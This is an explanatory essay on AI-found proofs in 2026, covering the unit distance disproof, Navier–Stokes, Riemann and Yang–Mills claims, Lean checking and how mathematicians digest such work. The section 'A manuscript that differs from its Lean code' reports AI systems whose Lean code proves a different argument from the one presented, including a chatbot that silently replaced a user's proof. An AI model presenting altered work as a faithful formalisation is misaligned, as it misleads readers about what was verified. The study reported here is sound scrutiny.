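Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number with squared length 65. The product (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i, and these point in two of the eight directions in the table. There are two factors to choose from for each prime, so there are 2<sup>t</sup> choices for *t* primes.

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system made by adding roots of polynomials, such as *i*, to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its elements. Adding *i* alone gives a field of degree 2. Adding √2 as well gives a field of degree 4, in which 17 has four factors instead of two:

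17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2)

5 + 2√2 = (1 + √2 + √2i)(1 + √2 − √2i)

5 − 2√2 = (1 − √2 + √2i)(1 − √2 − √2i)

These factors form two conjugate pairs. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number with squared length 17, and there are now four ways to choose the factors instead of two. If a prime splits into *f* conjugate pairs, there are 2<sup>f</sup> choices, all giving the same squared length. Erdős kept one field and used more primes, while the model kept a fixed set of primes and let the degree of the field grow.

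In larger fields, a new problem arises because the integers crowd together. For example, the powers of √2 − 1 approach zero, so a small disc in the plane contains infinitely many integers of the field. To separate them, mathematicians use both possible values of √2, 1.414… and −1.414…. Each reading turns an element of the field into a different complex number. A field of degree 2*f* has *f* such readings, counting each conjugate pair once, and together they give each element a position in 2*f* dimensions. There the integers form a lattice, a regular grid with gaps between its points.

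The construction takes all the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane by keeping only one of the *f* complex numbers for each point. In the CM fields it uses, if one of an element's complex numbers has length 1, all of them do. Two lattice points that differ by such an element have projections exactly one unit apart.

### The two lemmas

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) builds its digest of the proof around two lemmas. One counts the elements of length 1, and the other turns them into unit distances in the plane.

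The counting is complicated because primes in many fields split into ideals, which are sets of numbers that multiply like factors, rather than into individual numbers. Ideals fall into classes, and the number of classes in a field *K* is its class number, h(K). The ratio of two ideals in the same class always corresponds to a number in *K*.

Suppose P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>s</sub> are prime ideals, one from each of *s* conjugate pairs. From pair *j*, take k<sub>j</sub> factors, some equal to P<sub>j</sub> and the rest to its conjugate. There are k<sub>j</sub> + 1 ways to do this, because P<sub>j</sub> can appear anywhere from 0 to k<sub>j</sub> times. At least one class must contain its fair share of the resulting products, so dividing the products in that class by one of them gives a collection of actual numbers α. Each α has the same length as its conjugate, so α divided by its conjugate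 has length 1. If *U* is the set of length-1 elements whose denominators use only these primes, up to a fixed power, then

|U| ≥ (k<sub>1</sub> + 1)(k<sub>2</sub> + 1) … (k<sub>s</sub> + 1) / h(K)

where |U| is the number of elements in *U*.

The geometric lemma starts with a lattice in *f* complex dimensions. It assumes that every lattice point except zero has at least one coordinate of length δ or more, where δ is at most 1, and that flattening never puts two points in the same place. It also assumes that at least u<sup>f</sup> lattice points have length 1 in every coordinate. Let *v* be at least V<sup>1/f</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup>, where V is the volume of one cell of the lattice. Then, for any R of 2 or more, some shifted copy of the lattice gives a set *P* of points in the plane with

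2ν(P) ≥ (πuR<sup>2</sup> / 4vδ<sup>2</sup>)<sup>f</sup>

|P| ≤ (9R<sup>2</sup> / δ<sup>2</sup>)<sup>f</sup>

Here ν(P) is the number of unit distances and R limits the length of each coordinate. The first inequality holds because every point at least one unit inside the edge of the region has u<sup>f</sup> partners. The second holds because the region can fit only a limited number of points separated by δ.

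Taking logarithms gives the exponent:

log(2ν(P)) / log|P| ≥ log(πuR<sup>2</sup> / 4vδ<sup>2</sup>) / log(9R<sup>2</sup> / δ<sup>2</sup>)

The degree has cancelled out, and the right-hand side is greater than 1 whenever *u* is greater than 36*v*/π. If there are fields of ever higher degree that satisfy this with the same *u*, *v* and δ, the number of points grows without limit while the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

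### Finding the fields

The class number or the lattice cells could grow too fast with the degree. Both depend on a quantity called the discriminant. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had found infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, in which the discriminant does not grow too fast. In the digest's example, it is at most r<sup>2f</sup>, where *r* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, or 510,510.

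To show that a tower is infinite, mathematicians study the group of its symmetries. They describe this group by generators, which are basic symmetries, and relations, which are equations between them. Golod and Shafarevich's theorem implies that a group of this kind with *d* generators is infinite if it has no more than d<sup>2</sup>/4 relations. The digest's tower has five generators and at most five relations. Making the prime 101 split completely in every field adds one relation, for a total of at most six. This is less than 25/4, so the tower is still infinite.

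The prime 101 then gives *f* conjugate pairs in a field of degree 2*f*. Alon and colleagues take *k* factors from each pair, which gives (k + 1)<sup>f</sup> products. The class number is at most the discriminant, so the counting lemma allows

u = (k + 1) / r<sup>2</sup>

and the size of the lattice cells allows v = r/2. The condition that *u* exceed 36*v*/π becomes

k + 1 > 18r<sup>3</sup> / π

Since *r* does not change, this only requires a large enough *k*, and a value of about 7.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> is enough to complete the disproof. The proof shows that a suitable class and a suitable shift of the lattice exist without identifying them.

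### From the model's proof to the digest

Daniel Litt, one of the digest's nine authors, says that Sellke and Sawhney asked him to check the proof because he knew about infinite towers of fields, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. His co-author Victor Wang thinks the checking went smoothly because the final argument is only a few pages long and at the level of a graduate course in number theory. People might have been less willing to go through the details of a longer argument. OpenAI turned to human experts here, although software called Lean can now check every step of some research proofs. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) shows this with papers that include two OpenAI manuscripts.

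The model's own argument was more delicate than the digest's. It used each factor at most once, so it needed many primes to get enough choices. Every prime that has to split completely adds relations to the group, and too many relations could make the tower finite. The model could allow for more relations by adding generators, but that enlarged the discriminant, so it had to show that the gain from the extra choices would outweigh the loss from the larger discriminant. With *l* primes in the discriminant, the loss in each degree is roughly e<sup>cl log l</sup> for some constant *c*, but the number of split primes *t* can be proportional to l<sup>2</sup>, so the gain of 2<sup>t</sup> eventually exceeds the loss.

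After reading this proof, Will Sawin realised that a single prime was enough if each of its factors could appear many times, which removed the need to balance the two quantities. The model had also used towers whose symmetry groups have sizes that are powers of 3. Wang suggested powers of 2 instead, which simplify the notation. According to the model's answer, using 3 avoids certain technical issues, but Alon and colleagues found the reason for this choice unclear.

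The digest also connects the proof to earlier research. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes in a similar way to study class groups. Hendrik Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from infinite towers, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used such towers to pack spheres in high dimensions. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had constructed towers in which infinitely many primes split completely. Their result would have allowed arbitrarily many split primes in the model's proof without enlarging the discriminant. The new step in the proof was to count elements of length 1 as the degree of the field went to infinity.

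The model's answer describes its method as "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument" but cites no papers. People at OpenAI added references later, including one to work by Hajir and Maire. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also co-wrote the digest, still considers the references inadequate. She points out that if a person omitted such references, mathematicians would assume that person had found the ideas independently, which makes little sense for a model trained on the literature. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to benefit from their work when they published it.

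### Larger exponents

The model did not calculate δ. The digest's version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The gain is tiny because *k* is so large. Using a factor many times produces enormous denominators, which make the lattice very fine and add many more points. The digest also uses the smallest *k* that works. By the same formula, a *k* 2.7 times as large would raise the gain to about 2.6 × 10<sup>−20</sup>.

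In his separate paper, Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014114. His main change was to allow primes that split only partly. Primes that split completely throughout a tower tend to be large, so the digest used 101, whereas Sawin could use small primes such as 2, 3 and 5. He also used a more general lattice and a better estimate of the number of classes. His final formula contains a list of primes, a whole number for each one and a few other settings, and other people could then try to find better values for these.

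| Source | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6.24 × 10<sup>−38</sup> |
| Sawin | 1.014114 |
| Emmerich, with Sawin's tower | 1.0152 |
| Emmerich and Cordella, with a larger tower | 1.031 |
| Tseng | 1.03158935 |
| Naslund | 1.0346749 |

Emmerich, who says he is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, treated Sawin's formula as an optimisation problem. He used an evolutionary search, as Thompson did for circuits, and it took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. He did not need to understand class field towers, because the number theory had become a formula with a list of conditions that a program could check.

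The last two results in the table come from MathOverflow. The web page *Erdős unit distance exponent* marks Naslund's result, which he obtained partly with ChatGPT, as unverified, and notes that Tseng supplied a reproducible certificate. Emmerich mentions reports from June 2026 of exponents above 1.036. Sawin calculated that his method could not raise the exponent above about 1.243 without improving its two main lemmas, so better settings alone can't reach the upper limit of 4/3.

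*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, takes another route. It also uses an infinite tower of fields, but flattens pairs of real coordinates onto the plane. The exponent it obtains is

1 + c<sub>0</sub> log log log n / log log n

where c<sub>0</sub> is a positive constant. This beats Erdős's grid for any value of his constant, but it still falls to 1, so it refutes only the stronger version of his conjecture.

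### Why people had missed it

According to Bloom, to find the counterexample a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to replace the Gaussian integers with other fields, and know enough about towers of fields to find suitable ones.

Even someone who tried other fields could easily have been discouraged. Sawin explains that the natural approach is to choose one field and use larger and larger regions of it, as Erdős did. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses, with no hint that a field of higher degree would help. The improvement appears only when the region stays bounded while the degree grows.

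Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using a varying family of fields with bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but considered this a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. He would have had to decide how large the primes and the region should be, and how many primes should split, with little intuition to help. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage here because they can explore such options for longer.

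OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text it produced while working on the problem. In one passage, the model wrote that a disproof would have to beat Erdős's bound for every constant, not just one. In another, which Alon and colleagues quote, it wrote that the enormous degree of some algebraic examples might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, who also worked on the digest, reports that most of the text is about attempts to build a counterexample. The model tried many ideas quickly, then developed the successful one methodically.

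The chain of thought therefore gives some idea of how the model found the proof, which the proof alone does not. But Gowers warns that a lot of thinking might lie behind each step the model writes down. The text also did not settle why the model preferred powers of 3. The finished proof, rather than the chain of thought, led Sawin to his simplification.

### Measuring difficulty by hints

Wood believes that if someone had brought together the mathematicians who wrote the digest a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's proof. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together and ask. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is complete. Nobody can now test Wood's claim on the same people, and the request would have given them an important piece of information,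 that the conjecture was false.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers proposes accounting for such information with an informal idea that his group at Cambridge calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof might be the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it.

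An expert could avoid needing hints by trying every possible sequence of them, so Gowers suggests a score of roughly

2<sup>k</sup> + t

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits, and *t* is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof with their help. There are 2<sup>k</sup> possible sequences of *k* bits. Suppose ten bits of hints leave 3,000 steps of work, for a score of 1,024 + 3,000 = 4,024. One more bit that reduces the work to 500 steps lowers the score to 2,548. Adding another three bits to save 200 more steps would raise it to 16,684, so those bits are not worth having. This prevents someone from making a proof look easy by including most of it in the hints.

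Gowers imagines a book that assigns short codes to common hints. For the unit distance problem, an expert might first get the one-bit hint "look for a counterexample". Another general hint would lead the expert from Erdős's grid to other number fields. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime ideals bounded in size. He thought this would help a lot but would probably not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise.

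Gowers admits that the measure has several weaknesses. It leaves out the time needed to explore a branching tree of hints, and a short hint may be very surprising. He had never considered disproving this conjecture, so a hint to look for a counterexample would have been worth more than one bit to him. One could correct for this by counting log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits for a hint the expert had given a probability of *p*. For someone 95% sure that the conjecture was true, the hint would be worth about 4.3 bits. But experts have different beliefs, knowledge and motivation, so each would give the proof a different score.

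Choosing hints fairly is also hard after seeing the answer. Gowers does not calculate a score for this proof and says he is "speculating wildly". He suspects its hints would be shorter than those for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about Erdős's related distinct distances problem, which needed several surprising ideas. This would fit his suggestion that AI has an advantage on problems where wide mathematical knowledge and a lot of patience can replace a long series of hints. He does not expect that limit to last, and bets that AI will soon solve problems that are harder to explain away with hindsight.

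### What mathematicians learned

Shankar calls the argument a very "human" but extremely ingenious proof, and takes it as evidence that models can have original ideas. His description fits how mathematicians digested the proof. Number theorists could simplify it within days because it used concepts they already had, whereas Krenn's group needed months to understand one of Urania's detectors. Wood cautions that one success does not show how often models' proofs turn out to be wrong.

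Bloom asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes, and answers with "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to such problems than people had suspected. But it did not provide a new geometric tool or reveal an unknown structure, whereas he thinks a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

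Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that adding and multiplying pairs of numbers from a set must give many different sums or many different products. They found sets of real numbers for which the number of sums and the number of products both grow more slowly than expected. The conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

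Sawin also worked out why the method has difficulty with the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances *n* points can have. Number fields offer a natural approach, but each useful prime ideal improves the result only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, where N is the ideal's size, rather than by a factor of at least 2. Even in the best case, using all the primes up to some number *m* would gain a factor of roughly log *m* in each degree. To make those primes behave as required, the tower would need about √(m/log m) primes in its discriminant, and the loss from including them would far exceed the gain. He found a similar obstacle to improving the known bound for unit distances in three dimensions.

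## Proofs of late 2026 that are checked but not yet understood

Number theorists could understand the unit distance proof quickly because it was a few pages long and used ideas they already knew. Between September and November 2026, AI systems proved much more famous statements, in proofs that run to hundreds of pages of text or millions of lines of code. Software has checked several of these proofs, so mathematicians are confident that those statements are true. For most of them, though, nobody yet claims to understand the whole argument.

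### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A file states a theorem, and the code that follows must derive it from definitions, axioms and previously checked results. Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Authors can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an assumption as a new axiom, but a complete proof must do neither. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or care.

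Lean cannot check whether a theorem states what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a fluid can reach infinite speed but forgets to require that its energy stay finite. Then a trivial solution is a fluid that fills all of space and moves as a single block at speed *t*/(1 − *t*), pushed by a suitable pressure. It starts at rest, obeys the equations and reaches infinite speed at time 1. Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about fluids from it.

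People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses to confirm that it expresses the intended problem. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, but Hindustan Times observes that Lean separates checking a proof from understanding it.

### OpenAI's forced Navier–Stokes proof

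The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to a small piece of fluid, and the second means the fluid cannot be compressed.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The alternative is a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one would settle it. Statements A and B are that smooth motion lasts forever when there is no outside force. C and D are that it can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force.

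OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem that, for any positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a limited region of space and time drives a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1 while its total energy stays bounded. The theorem does not cover fluids without an outside force.

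Allowing a force makes the problem easier in one respect. Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up without limit and rearrange the first equation to find the force it needs:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

But the terms on the right normally become infinite along with the speed, so the force does too. The force stays smooth only if the terms cancel almost perfectly as they grow without limit.

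Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close to producing a singularity with a smooth force for several fluid equations without using AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force. The combined flow had a singularity, but the combined force was not smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, extended this approach with AI. The day before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof of blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

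OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner as it shrinks, "like spaghetti". Its energy can stay finite because less and less fluid moves at the highest speeds. For example, if a region's width, depth and length halve while the fluid in it doubles in speed, the volume falls to an eighth and the square of the speed quadruples, so the kinetic energy halves.

OpenAI assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that smooth fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents first found a singularity in the Euler equations without an outside force, after around 50 hours. OpenAI then gave this result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved more agents to the problem, and passed the most useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another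 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI drew on work he and Alpöge had done with its tools, which the company denies.

The result was a 166-page manuscript and, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), 616,000 lines of Lean. The agents also generated about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) puts at roughly 100 billion words. At 500 words per manuscript page, that is more than a million words of work for every word of proof. The unit distance model's chain of thought gave readers some idea of how it found its proof, but nobody could read a complete record of the agents' search.

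Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians generally believed the proof because the Lean code compiled, but had learned little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

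Fields medallist Terence Tao had described such an outcome in a series of posts five days before the announcement. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company running the whole search privately and technically solving the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof was also hard to read at first. According to Scientific American, Lean had verified it, but the language models' English explanation was barely readable, so the two mathematicians began working through the steps and rewriting them. Gamburd notes that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have given a comparable explanation of the Navier–Stokes proof.

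The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it would not hurry its evaluation. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### A manuscript that differs from its Lean code

In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's manuscript with the Lean code and found that the two do not contain the same proof.

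They first illustrate the problem with a simple example. A user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, which showed that the theorem was true but not that the user's proof was valid.

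One of the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns a function *F* on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. The proof needs a function φ that satisfies

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y<sub>1</sub> + ∂φ/∂y<sub>2</sub> = F

and it needs to know that the derivatives of φ are not too large. The manuscript bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

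The manuscript's number comes from splitting *F* into waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies *k* = (k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub>):

1. Solving for φ divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>, apart from a constant. This number can be as small as roughly 1/|k|, so the division can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|.
2. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies the wave by up to about |k|<sup>m</sup>.
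3. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|<sup>m + 4</sup>.
4. This leaves terms of size 1/|k|<sup>3</sup>, which have a finite sum over all the frequencies in two dimensions.

The Lean proof arranges the calculation so that the terms shrink like 1/|k|<sup>4</sup>. This requires one more derivative, so its theorem assumes more about *F* and is weaker. The example does not reveal a mistake in the manuscript, since the sum in the last step is finite, but Lean has not checked the manuscript's bound. In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

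Bastounis and colleagues explain that such differences are likely whenever an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem. The system can repair or replace steps because the test does not require it to preserve the original reasoning. Translating the Lean code back into English would not solve the problem, since someone would have to check that translation.

The study's authors do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that one of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, Lean has verified only the proof in code, and the proof that people can read still needs ordinary review.

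### A readable version of the vortex proof

Lei and Ren (2026) began that work within weeks with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, which rewrites the first half of OpenAI's manuscript more accessibly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they add a simpler linear model that explains the vortex's inner core more clearly.

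The construction starts with a swirling flow that is symmetrical around an axis and approximately self-similar, meaning that it keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks. To describe such a flow, the proof measures distances relative to the current size of the core. For instance, it replaces the distance *r* from the axis with

X = r<sup>2</sup> / 2q

where *q* is a scale that falls to zero at the singularity. When *q* has fallen by a factor of 100, a point with the same *X* is ten times closer to the axis.

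This flow does not satisfy the equations exactly, even after a series of corrections. Lei and Ren split the error into two parts. One shrinks faster than any power of the time left before the singularity, so a smooth outside force can supply it. The other is too large for that, so something in the fluid's own motion has to cancel it.

The second half of the proof cancels this error with rapid pulses. Suppose the velocity of a pulse alternates between +3 and −3. Its average is zero, but the average of its square is 9. The term (u · ∇)u in the equations depends on products of velocities, so fast pulses can have a steady effect on the main flow without adding to its average velocity. An average of squares cannot be negative, so pulses can cancel only some errors. This is presumably why the main flow must satisfy what Lei and Ren call an admissible cone condition.

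The idea in the digest is fairly simple. The main vortex only has to be approximately right, because small, fast oscillations can make up most of the difference. Mathematicians had already used oscillations to build much rougher solutions of fluid equations, and Part II cites several examples. It is too early to say whether others can use the combination of an approximate vortex and oscillations to prove something new. The digest also provides a human check of the manuscript, which is useful because the Lean code contains a different argument from the manuscript.

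### More proofs than people can read

OpenAI and Alpöge announced several more results that autumn. The table shows what they had published by late November and how far others had checked it.

| Result | Announced | Published material | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes | 8 September | 166 pages, 616,000 lines of Lean | Lean code compiles; manuscript still under review |
| 372 open problems | 6 October | 722 manuscripts, 42% with complete Lean proofs | 3 withdrawn and 14 repaired by 10 October |
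| Yang–Mills existence | 26 October | About 1 million lines of Lean | Five physicists satisfied; 1,147-page text withheld |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 4-page note, 17 million lines of Lean | Certified by Lean specialists |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes | 20 November | 79 pages | Cannot be fully checked without an unreleased data file |

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the October release a few days after it appeared. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the release and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing time on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Only 21% were counterexamples, so mathematicians can no longer say that AI succeeds mainly by finding them.

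When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten problems, so anyone trying to understand the others has to work from the finished proofs.

One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all these zeros have a real part of ½. If so, the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly √x.

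OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to x to roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>. For x = 10<sup>16</sup>, that is about 10<sup>14</sup>, compared with 10<sup>8</sup> if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The proof fills 199 pages, but the Lean statement has nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, so it is unusually easy to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

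The Yang–Mills problem is another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. The problem is to show that the theory makes sense mathematically, without approximations, and to prove that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap.

OpenAI said that its model had solved the first half, and asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. But they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. OpenAI had not released that text or explained why not.

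The argument is known to build on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. His remark suggests that the proof may contain much hard work and few surprising ideas, but mathematicians cannot judge that without the text. Witten expects a proof of the mass gap to teach physicists more, and thinks it is a long way off.

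### The Riemann and unforced Navier–Stokes claims

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had chosen the general approach and guided the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge warned that he was not an expert in those parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

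Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes a joint announcement of 21 November by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the software, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its standard library. They certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. But the newspaper's article of 25 November says that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. The certification is probably the better guide because it is more specific and names the organisations responsible. Maynard was 98% or 99% confident in the proof.

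Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so a proof was valuable mainly for the ideas it might contain. Alpöge said his Lean code was "full of garbage" and that he expected most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone found a simpler one. His work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages of text, which he had not released.

Mathematicians had more success with an earlier result about the same function. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from a previous best of about 42%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, mathematicians read and condensed the argument before it was formalised in Lean, and a later proof reached the same bounds by a different method.

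Alpöge and Buckmaster's other claim of 20 November is that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's September proof, which left open whether smooth motion always lasts when there is no such force. The fluid starts in smooth motion, because a fluid at rest would stay at rest if nothing disturbed it. The proof depends on a file of numerical data that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released as of late November, so nobody else could fully check it.

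### Proof digestion

Tao expected some of these difficulties. In his August essay, based on a lecture he gave to the International Congress of Mathematicians, he divides work on a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly in writing. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept the result, and it finally becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. In this last stage, people restate the theorem in its most natural form and often replace its first proof with a better one.

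AI has made it much faster to find proofs and, with Lean, to verify them. Tao warns that this will cause "proof indigestion" if people cannot explain the verified proofs, and journals cannot review the explained ones, as fast as they arrive.

Better writing by AI would help, but it could also hide which steps of a proof are difficult. Mathematicians writing up a proof tend to leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. An AI system can produce a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from" by giving routine and difficult steps the same polish.

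Tao has digested one AI result himself, which Alpöge announced in July. It is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, rules that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. The Jacobian of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space at each point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first.

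Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation, but *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explains why its existence is surprising. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360. Its Jacobian can have degree 18, which allows 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero. A trial-and-error search would therefore have to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 adjustable numbers, and would be very unlikely to succeed.

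Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying polynomials of low degree, which makes most of the cancellations follow from the construction, but he found no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one of them. The example was much easier to verify than the Navier–Stokes proof, but it still needed explaining, because checking that the coefficients vanish does not show why they do.

### What to reward and when to publish

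Digesting a proof takes a lot of skilled work, but mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Tao argues that they should put less emphasis on being first and more on explaining, refereeing and simplifying results. He also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if Lean has verified it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regards theorems as a residue of mathematical work and understanding as its real product, and points out that institutions have never worked out how to fund understanding directly.

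Timothy Gowers suggests judging AI systems by more than the number of problems they solve. According to Gamburd, Gowers proposed in August that people look for proofs whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". People can apply this test only after digesting a proof, so it discourages hasty claims but cannot help them choose which of 722 manuscripts to read first.

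Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard, published a declaration saying that AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark was "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community". OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on assessing and communicating results, but not on how fast to pursue them.

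Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof, is more optimistic. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes his thought experiment about a library containing every possible proof. Mathematicians there could never write a new proof, but Litt thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he says, because the job is already to understand things.

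The number theorist Frank Calegari used this library to defend Alpöge's decision to publish. Brian Conrad of Stanford University had called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. According to Hindustan Times, Calegari replied that Alpöge had picked the right book and had not presented himself as its author in the usual sense. Calegari thinks mathematicians can now start work on the Riemann hypothesis.

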